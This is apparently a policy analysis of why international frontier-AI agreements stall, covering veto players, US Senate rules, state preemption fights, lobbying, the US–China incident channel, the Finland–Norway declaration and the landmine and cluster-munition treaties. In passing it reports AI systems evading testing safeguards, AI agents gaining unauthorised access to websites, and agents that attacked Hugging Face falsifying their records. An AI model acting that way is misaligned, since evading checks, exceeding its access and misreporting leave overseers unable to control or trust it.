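Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a government can't make a concession or won't, and negotiators have a reason to blur the difference. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, pointed out in 1960 that a negotiator who visibly can't make concessions may get better terms. In the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called such complaints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". A negotiator's claim to be constrained is therefore weak evidence that the constraint is real.

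Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, offers a way to compare the obstacles within different countries by looking at their veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. Change becomes harder when there are more veto players and when their positions are further apart. It also becomes harder when the members of each body agree more closely, because fewer of them can be won over.

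### A worked example

Suppose two states are negotiating how strictly to regulate frontier AI, on a scale from 0 to 100. State A can approve anything from 20 to 60, and state B anything from 50 to 90. They can agree on any text from 50 to 60, and if they choose the midpoint of that range, they will settle on 55.

A's upper limit depends on its approval rule. Suppose its legislature has 100 members, and each accepts any text from 20 up to a personal maximum. When the members are ranked from the highest maximum to the lowest, the 51st has a maximum of 60 and the 67th has a maximum of 45. A can then approve texts up to 60 under simple majority rule, but only up to 45 if it requires a two-thirds majority. Since B will not go below 50, the two-thirds rule makes a deal impossible, even though no legislator has changed their mind.

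A smaller cut could have helped A's government if it preferred lighter rules. With a limit of 52, the two states could still agree on anything from 50 to 52, and splitting the difference would give 51 instead of 55. This is the advantage Schelling described, but it carries the risk that the limit falls too low for any agreement, as it did at 45.

Adding a veto player doesn't always make a deal harder to reach. If A had a second chamber that accepted anything from 10 to 70, A could still approve the same texts as before. But a second chamber that accepted nothing above 48 would make a deal impossible.

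Now suppose A keeps its simple majority, so its legislature would approve texts up to 60, but A's leader wants nothing stricter than 30. The talks fail again, and the leader can blame the legislature. Putnam's example is the Treaty of Versailles, which people usually remember as a defeat in the US Senate. He cites evidence that perhaps 80% of the public and the Senate would have accepted the treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, which Britain and France could also accept. President Woodrow Wilson refused the reservations, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing."

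An easier approval rule would save the talks in which A's limit fell to 45, but it wouldn't help when a leader stops at 30. A leader who lacks the votes should also behave differently from one who doesn't want a deal. The first has reason to look for a form of agreement that needs fewer votes, bargain with the legislators closest to accepting, or hold a trial vote to show the other side what is impossible. If a leader has these options and tries none, the more likely explanation is that they don't want the deal.

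### What the US Senate can and can't stop

American officials can plausibly blame the Senate, because 34 of its 100 members can defeat a treaty. But the United States makes most of its international commitments in other ways, as *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for Congress, explains.

| Form | Who must agree in Washington | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | The Senate can attach conditions, and the president must accept them in order to ratify |
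| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority of both chambers | Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | It can't go beyond the powers the president already has |
| Non-binding instrument | The president | It creates no legal obligation |

Trump's understanding with Xi Jinping on human control of military AI belongs in the last row. Trump did not need the Senate's permission for it. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the two governments did not include it in any written statement after their talks.

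The approval rule for some agreements favours the president. Trump's civilian nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia will take effect after 14 December unless both chambers vote to stop it, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. Trump could veto their resolution, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. The deal could therefore survive with the support of only 34 senators, the same number that could defeat a treaty. Congress created this procedure by law for nuclear cooperation and could create a similar one for AI.

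Some constraints remain even with these alternatives. A president who promised that American companies would limit their training runs would probably need a new law to enforce the promise, and the next president could abandon an executive agreement. But a president doesn't need a vote in Congress to offer to negotiate, share the government's own test results or warn another government about an incident.

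### The fight over state AI laws

Congress hasn't decided what frontier developers must do at home, which makes it harder for any president to commit them to rules abroad. Much of the argument is about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws and that cut off some broadband money for states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The industry argues for a single standard mainly on cost. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, but the estimate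 depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

The executive branch has tried several times to override state laws without a new statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission proposal under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority.

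The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not yet accepted the changes.

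The bill also matters for diplomacy, because mandatory reporting would give Washington something to pass on through its incident channel with China.

The White House has also opposed frontier AI rules written by Republicans. In February 2026 it told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. Fiefia plans to bring the bill back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

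The letter shows how far the administration will go to stop a state rule it dislikes. It is weaker evidence about international rules, because an official who wanted a single national standard could object to any state bill, even a sensible one. Fiefia's easy victory suggests that Republican voters in his district did not hold the bill against him.

### Lobbying, voters and the midterm elections

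AI companies have no formal veto, but they could make an agreement politically damaging for a president. From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, puts the total at $7.5 million, up 61% in a year. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

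These totals don't show what the companies wanted. Anthropic's filing covers chip export controls and child safety, among other subjects. OpenAI discussed security tests for its most advanced models and frameworks for overseeing them. None of these subjects amounts to a campaign against international agreements.

People linked to rival developers have also funded opposing sides in elections. Arab48 (2026), relaying an investigation by The Intercept, describes two networks of political committees. Investors and officials linked to OpenAI back one, Leading the Future. The other, Public First, wants stricter rules, and its supporters include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries but only about $8.5 million before the general election. Spending for and against Alex Bores, a New York candidate who had written a state AI bill, reached $21.3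 million.

Company leaders also disagree in public. Amodei asked leading firms in September to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted to let safety measures catch up, according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger. An industry this divided can't act as a single veto player, although one very large donor might still influence a president.

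Voters are more worried about AI than the president is. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump, tech giants agree voluntary AI safety standards* (2026). In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills or construction near their homes, so the exit poll doesn't show support for a treaty. But it weakens the claim that the public would punish a president for negotiating one.

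Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. From January they will be able to pass bills and summon company executives and officials. If everyone votes, they will still need 11 Republican senators to approve a treaty or override a veto, and an override will also take up to 31 House Republicans. They can't start international talks themselves, because the Supreme Court treats negotiating treaties as the president's exclusive power.

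### Are the American refusals a constraint or a preference?

Trump's refusals look like a preference, partly because of how he explained them. In September, days after meeting Xi in Washington, he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". On cooperating with China, he said he "would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. If he had wanted an agreement but lacked the votes, he could easily have blamed the Senate, but he didn't. On 19 November, sixteen days after his party lost Congress, he said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

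Some of the pressure from Congress has pushed Trump towards a deal. Before the September summit, seventeen senators urged him to negotiate a formal agreement with China on frontier AI, with technical means of verifying it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. All seventeen were Democrats, and they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, as IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports. A president who wanted a treaty would therefore have had some support in the Senate, though seventeen votes are far short of the 67 needed to approve one.

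When the Senate removed the moratorium on state laws, Trump pursued much the same goal by executive order, so he looks for another route when Congress denies him something he wants. He could have used executive agreements or non-binding instruments to offer China common tests for frontier models, but he has used them only for the incident channel and the understanding on military AI.

Trump made a similar choice at home. At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with him. *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards* (Rozen and Alper, 2026) reports that the accord states no consequences for a company that fails to comply. The companies had just agreed to work with independent auditors, so he could have asked Congress to make audits compulsory while they were on record in favour of them. He didn't, so it is unclear whether they would have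 resisted a legal duty.

The best argument that domestic politics constrains Trump concerns his supporters rather than the Senate. Putnam notes that leaders avoid deals that would break up the coalition behind them, even if the legislature would approve. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, and other AI executives and investors were also among its largest individual donors that year. Trump may fear losing this money. However, the donors may have given because they already liked his policy, and several company leaders have since asked for a slower pace. Trump also can't run again, so he has less to fear from donors than most politicians do, though his party still needs them.

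The Biden administration resisted covering private companies in the Council of Europe convention because it was waiting for Congress, so in this case a domestic constraint did contribute to a weaker text. The same constraint may return under a future president who wants a treaty, since Republicans hold 44 Senate seats and 34 votes can defeat one.

The new Congress should provide a better test of whether domestic constraints explain the stall. If it passes a law on audits and incident reporting in 2027 and Trump signs it, the United States could offer to accept the same duties in an international agreement at almost no extra cost to its companies. If Trump still refused to make that offer, the absence of domestic law would not explain his refusal.

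### Britain: principles before a bill

A British government with a parliamentary majority faces few veto players. Ministers negotiate and sign treaties, then lay them before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The House of Commons can keep blocking ratification, but the governing party usually controls it. A treaty that placed duties on companies would also need a law, which such a government can normally pass.

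In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate on the developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, it has not passed such a law. In late 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, even though a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

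There are sensible reasons for choosing this order of events. Britain might lose investment, or access to new models, if it regulated American companies on its own. International support could also help Burnham at home. Putnam's main example of this is the Bonn summit of 1978, where the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, appeared to give in to foreign demands for economic stimulus. Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus but would have struggled to get it past his finance ministry and the central bank without a summit deal.

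Britain's decision to wait for other countries before legislating also has a drawback, because other governments can't see which duties it would be willing to put into law. Biden's negotiators wanted Congress to act before a treaty limited its choices, whereas Burnham wants other countries to act before Parliament does. If one government waits for domestic law and the other for an international agreement, both can wait indefinitely without either objecting to a rule. Britain's position could therefore contribute to default inaction, but Parliament isn't forcing Burnham to take it.

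### The EU: many vetoes and a delayed law

The European Union faces more internal hurdles than Britain. The Commission usually negotiates for the EU on AI, but national governments must authorise the talks and conclude the agreement, and the European Parliament must consent to most agreements. In the Council of Europe's talks on an AI convention, these hurdles kept the Commission from bargaining over national security, but the EU still ratified the convention.

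The 16-month delay to the AI Act's high-risk obligations is harder to classify. They cover uses such as screening job applicants and assessing credit. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, when companies were complaining about costs and the technical standards they needed were late. It also proposed lighter paperwork for mid-sized companies and more central oversight of systems built on general-purpose models.

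The EU needed a new law to postpone the old one, so a majority of governments and of the Parliament had to support the delay, and a minority with a veto could not have imposed it. In Putnam's terms, enough of the people whose approval was needed had moved towards lighter or later rules, and the EU's negotiators may now be able to promise less than in 2024.

But we can learn little about frontier AI from the delay. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and include extra requirements for the most capable models. If an international agreement required roughly the same, the EU would have little left to approve. None of the stalled frontier proposals reached the EU as a finished text, so its procedures can't be why they stalled.

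### China: planned legislation and party control

In China, the State Council oversees treaty negotiations, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies the important ones. The Communist Party's leaders control both bodies, so a Chinese diplomat can't credibly say that the legislature would reject a deal. Putnam argues that entrenched dictatorships in general find it easier to approve agreements but harder to cite domestic opposition as a reason to refuse terms. When China leaves a signed treaty unratified, as it has with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights since 1998, the leadership has chosen not to proceed.

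The leaders may still disagree among themselves or need cooperation from below. Putnam's idea of ratification also covers bureaucracies and armies, and he mentions that Japan's military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930. China's internet regulator, economic planners and armed forces probably want different things from AI rules, but they settle most of their arguments in private, and outsiders can't measure how much these disagreements limit Xi.

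China has no comprehensive AI law yet. The State Council placed a draft on its legislative plan in 2023, and in November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Regulators already impose duties on AI companies without such a law. Rules they issued in 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and require providers whose services can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment. The government could use the same kind of regulation to make companies report incidents.

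The missing law therefore doesn't explain why China hasn't named any international limit on frontier developers that it would accept. Party control may help explain its caution about inspections, since an outsider who examined a model's training data could learn how the authorities censor it. That caution would be the leadership's own preference, so foreign governments couldn't remove it by helping Xi win votes.

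### The case that domestic explanations are overused

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that domestic politics explains stalls. Some group at home always dislikes an agreement, so the explanation fits nearly every refusal. Nobody can observe a win-set directly, and Putnam found that even the professional negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in one another's countries. Leaders also influence what their supporters will accept. If a president spends two years calling international rules a globalist scheme and his party's senators then oppose a treaty, he is partly responsible for their opposition.

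Defenders can reply that a constraint may be strongest when no ratification vote takes place. In July 1997 the US Senate resolved, 95 to 0, that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that bound rich countries without setting commitments for developing ones. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year but never submitted it to the Senate for approval. An analyst who looked only for a ratification vote would have missed the Senate's opposition, which was the main obstacle.

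The reply works for Kyoto because the senators had put their opposition on record before the negotiations ended. The Senate also recorded its opposition to the treaty banning nuclear tests, which it rejected by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. For AI, the clearest recorded vote is the 99 to 1 against the moratorium, and that vote kept regulation possible. A government that blames its legislature for refusing a frontier AI agreement should be able to point to comparable evidence of opposition, such as a resolution, a hostile committee or a count of votes, because without it the constraint is only a possibility.

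### The stalls compared

In the table below, a domestic constraint explains a stall if removing it would probably have ended the stall. It contributes if it was one of several causes, and it is an excuse if a government cites it, or could cite it, when the real reason is something else. Some stalls show no sign of a domestic constraint. The table omits the Paris statement because Britain and the United States opted out of it without stopping it.

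Only one of the eight cases reached a decision on domestic approval, and in that case the EU approved. Most of the others stalled before there was a text for a legislature to reject. Domestic constraints are most convincing as an explanation for stalls at the late stages, when governments have to ratify a treaty or build the systems it requires.

| Stall | Stage where it stopped | Was domestic approval tested? | Role of the domestic constraint |
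|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons (2026) | Mandate | No | Excuse: Russia's delegate cited missing instructions, but they matched Moscow's policy |
| Frontier AI rules in the G20 (2026) | Agenda | No | None found: no member is known to have proposed a rule |
| Power for the UN's Global Dialogue to agree a text (2025) | Mandate | No | None found: the drafts don't show who objected |
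| Shared risk thresholds promised in Seoul (2024–25) | Drafting | No | Contributes: the US administration changed before the Paris summit |
| Full coverage of private companies in the Council of Europe convention (2024) | Drafting | No | Contributes: Congress had not decided how to regulate them |
| Entry into force of the same convention | Ratification | Yes, in the EU, which ratified | May explain it: some signatories could be waiting for domestic laws |
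| US–China incident channel (2026) | Implementation | No | Contributes: a US reporting law is still only a bill |
| US–China limits on frontier AI development | Agenda | No | Excuse, if Washington cites it: Trump says he doesn't want limits |

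## What states agree to outside the stalled talks

When a government refuses a rule in one forum but accepts part of it in another, comparing the two helps to show what it objected to. A state that rejects a treaty but endorses a voluntary declaration on the same subject probably objects more to the legal obligation than to the subject. But moving to another forum usually changes several things. In the new forum, other states may have no veto, other governments may not be watching, the agreement may not be binding, or there may be no prospect of inspection. The analyst has to work out which of these mattered.

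The table compares four AI arrangements from late 2026 with two older treaties that governments wrote after leaving consensus talks.

| Arrangement | Can other states veto it? | Audience of other governments? | Legally binding? | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel (2026) | No | No | No | None |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI (2026) | No | No | No, and in no published text | None |
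| Finland–Norway declaration on frontier AI (2026) | No | Yes | No | Suggested for a future institution |
| Britain's planned Manchester Compact (2027) | Yes, if the G20 adopts it by consensus | Yes | Probably not | Independent checks proposed |
| Landmine treaty (1997) | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly self-reporting |
| Cluster munitions treaty (2008) | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly self-reporting |

### The US–China incident channel

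After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September 2026, each government published a list of results. One of the eight items in the Chinese foreign ministry's list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), is about AI. The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House list, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), describes both in almost the same words.

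The lists differ on what to call the technology. According to the White House, the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list does not include this agreement and still uses "artificial intelligence". The lists also differ on the timing of the next exchange, which is "in November" in the Chinese text and "by November" in the American one.

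Neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had last held an official AI dialogue in May 2024, Xiao notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

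The United States was willing to cooperate on AI incidents, and VietNamNet reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a notification system for them to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, the weekend before the summit. But Trump made clear that he wanted nothing that would slow American companies. Before the talks he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and he said this was China's position too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that afterwards, in the remarks where he ruled out "putting on brakes", he put the American lead at a year or more and said "I'm not looking to open it up". He also said that little of the talks was about AI, and that most of that time went on his new name for it.

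These positions are compatible, because a government that promises to report accidents can still train any model it likes and doesn't have to share its methods. The agreement suggests that Trump objects to limits and to sharing technology, rather than to every arrangement with China. It also counts against blaming third-country vetoes or the need for Senate approval for the absence of limits on frontier development. Neither could have stopped a non-binding bilateral deal, yet the two leaders agreed only to talk and to warn each other.

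### Does the channel work?

On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen nine days later to advance the dialogue. Reuters, Bloomberg and China's state news agency do not mention an exchange of testing practices in their accounts of that meeting. In early December neither side had announced whether the channel was operating, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*.

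Ten weeks is a short time to build one, particularly when neither country has settled what its companies must report. Experts also disagree about the reporting threshold. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected both sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese company's servers but damaged nothing, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

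A warning also has to be believable. Suppose an AI agent from one country disrupts hospitals in the other, and the victim initially thinks an attack and an accident are equally likely. The first government calls to say it was an accident. If an innocent government would make that call with probability 0.9 and an attacker with probability 0.6, the call lowers the probability of an attack only from 50% to 40%. If the caller also hands over technical records that pass checks, which an innocent government could do with probability 0.8 and an attacker with probability 0.1, the probability falls to about 8%.

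The numbers are invented, but they show why the channel needs technical staff and agreed evidence as well as a telephone line. Even an honest government might struggle to produce the evidence, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their records. The records could also reveal how a company's models work. Triolo thought whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

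Governments can also ignore a communication channel when they most need it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026, the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese list of results.

Other governments want similar arrangements. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for crisis hotlines between the West and China and for agreement on incident reporting and testing (Wickham, *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*).

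### Human control of military AI

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November is known mainly from a television interview that Bessent gave the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described it in at least two ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

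An army could obey the second rule while breaking the first. If a commander approves an offensive and drones then choose their own targets for a week, a human was involved in launching the operation but not in each decision to strike.

The word "involved" is also vague. An officer who approves a hundred suggested targets an hour is involved in every strike, but has an average of 36 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

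China's published account doesn't confirm any of Bessent's versions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate about AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, with no reference to armed forces. The only agreement Xinhua reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. China may have agreed to the military point in private, or Bessent may have made Xi's general remark more specific.

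In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their published accounts. The 2026 understanding covers more decisions, but neither government has published its wording.

While Trump and Xi met, delegates in Geneva were arguing over a mandate for rules on autonomous weapons. In September, American and Russian delegates there had removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Two months later, according to Bessent, Trump accepted that humans should be involved in any military decision. The United States therefore seems willing to endorse the principle, but it resists a specific duty that other governments could cite against it and that might later become law.

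The understanding has not visibly changed American plans. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones. Bessent said that requiring a human for major operations had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he called Chinese models dangerous and said the United States must stay ahead.

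Trump's language did become warmer. He spoke of "joint guardrails" and told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. In the same week he told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed globalist regulation. He may distinguish between rules he negotiates with Xi and rules that an international body supervises, which would fit a genuine sovereignty objection. Or he may have been telling each audience what it wanted to hear. A written proposal for moderate regulations would help show which explanation is right.

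### The Finland–Norway declaration

On 21 September, during the UN General Assembly's high-level meetings, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a declaration on frontier AI. It opens by warning of "serious risks to safety and security" and referring to AI systems that have recently evaded testing safeguards (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

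The leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider creating an institution that would write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and convene governments once AI models reach certain levels of capability, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The text doesn't define those levels or create the institution, and the leaders don't ask anyone to slow or stop AI development.

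Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed the declaration, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Some reports counted 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The other signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration is still open for signature.

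The United States, China, Britain, France and India did not sign the call to keep AI under human control at its launch. Neither did Italy and Poland, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays an interview that Stubb and Støre gave to Politico. The call did not need these countries' consent, so they opted out without blocking it.

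The sponsors had clearly considered that the US might refuse. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, within the UN. But he wanted to keep other options open so that people would not reject the idea just because of the UN's involvement, according to SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*. Støre suggested that the G7 or the G20 could take up the subject, since they are more focused than the UN. This resembles what Crenson found in Gary, where campaigners wrote their ordinance with US Steel's likely reaction in mind, although Stubb and Støre published their proposal anyway.

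American officials have given no detailed account of why they stayed out. In speeches that week, they rejected global control of AI, which would include the proposed institution. Mandatory testing would have been a second obstacle, because Trump has relied on voluntary arrangements with companies at home. If the sponsors dropped the institution and the United States still refused to join, the objection to testing would look more important.

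The declaration also changes the assessment of the G20 talks. According to the US commerce secretary, every G20 member had endorsed the Carolina Principles on 2 September. Nineteen days later, the leaders of several members, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Turkey and the EU, asked for mandatory testing of frontier models. These members probably already held that view when their ministers met in Chapel Hill, but no published account shows any of them proposing such a rule there. Low priority is therefore a weaker explanation for the apparent lack of a proposal than it seemed. They may have thought a proposal would fail with the United States in the chair.

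That evidence is limited because the leaders who signed in New York were not the ministers who attended the G20 meeting, and a prime minister can sign a declaration without asking what carrying it out would require. The declaration was easy to join because it was not binding. If Stubb and Støre circulated a treaty, perhaps only a handful of the twenty countries would sign it.

### Britain and the Manchester Compact

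Britain said it did not sign because it preferred to develop AI safety standards through the G20, which it will chair in 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). ChannelNews suggests that some absent countries wanted to launch their own text. France also fits that description, because two days after the declaration's launch its foreign minister told the Security Council that governments should set rules together within the UN.

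The British Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Andy Burnham would use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. These four subjects do not include a new UN institution, and three of them overlap with the Finnish and Norwegian declaration.

Britain also has reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington. Its AI Security Institute tests leading American models before their release and relies on companies under American jurisdiction for access. A government worried about losing that access would rather negotiate in a group that includes the United States than sign a text that Trump's officials might call a step towards global governance. But a government that simply wanted to lead would make the same choice, so Britain's absence in September is consistent with either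 motive.

The negotiations could help show whether Britain is motivated more by fear of Washington or by wanting credit for a strong agreement. If the American delegation objects to independent checks and Britain removes them at once, without asking for anything in return, fear of Washington would be the better explanation. A British government that mainly wanted credit would probably fight for the provision, or publish it as a chair's statement with the support of most members, as the American presidency did in 2026 when China had reservations about a finance text.

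The US response to the Compact will also help show what the country objects to. Its largest companies have already agreed to work with independent auditors, so a voluntary commitment to independent checks would require little change from them. If the United States accepts such a commitment in the G20 after staying out of the September declaration, its main objection was probably to a UN institution or to compulsory tests. If it refuses even a voluntary commitment, American officials could no longer say that they oppose only central control.

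China may be more willing to agree to keep AI under human oversight than to disclose its risks to other countries. Xi has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control, but he has not said which risks Chinese companies should report to foreigners.

### How two weapons bans escaped the veto

The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are the best-known cases of supporters leaving a consensus forum and finishing the negotiations without the states that had prevented agreement there.

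When the parties to the CCW reviewed its rules in 1995 and 1996, many governments wanted it to ban antipersonnel mines, but under the consensus rule they got only tighter restrictions. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to come back and sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. Austria wrote a draft, and delegations discussed it at several meetings before a final negotiation in Oslo in September 1997.

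Two rules protected the text in Oslo. Governments had to endorse the aim of a ban before they could take part fully, and the conference could adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, but withdrew its proposals after the other governments refused. In December, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 states signed the treaty, which took effect in March 1999.

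Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. In November 2006, the CCW's review conference declined to open negotiations on a ban. Norway then hosted a meeting in February 2007 at which 46 governments pledged to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. In May 2008, 107 states adopted one in Dublin, and it took effect in August 2010.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of both treaties. The bans still had a considerable effect. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine in 2013, but have risen since, largely because of wars in which non-members or armed groups laid new mines.

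The bans also affected countries that had not joined them. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and political difficulties with sales abroad. But this influence was reversible. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024.

In both cases, a majority that had failed under the consensus rule produced a treaty within fifteen months of organising its own talks, which is strong evidence that the veto had been the main obstacle. Someone also had to offer a draft, a deadline and a venue, as Canada and Norway did. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could have taken the same route but have stayed in the CCW, so the veto alone can't explain why they have no treaty.

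### Why the method suits frontier AI less well

Each state that joined the landmine treaty gave up its own mines, so the treaty had an effect even without the largest powers. But an AI treaty among the twenty countries behind the September declaration would mostly restrict things their companies don't do, because most of the computing power behind frontier AI is in the United States and China.

Stigma would also work less well for AI than for landmines. Journalists can photograph a child injured by a mine, and mines stay in the ground as evidence. A company that skips a safety test leaves no comparable evidence, and the public may never learn of it unless something goes wrong.

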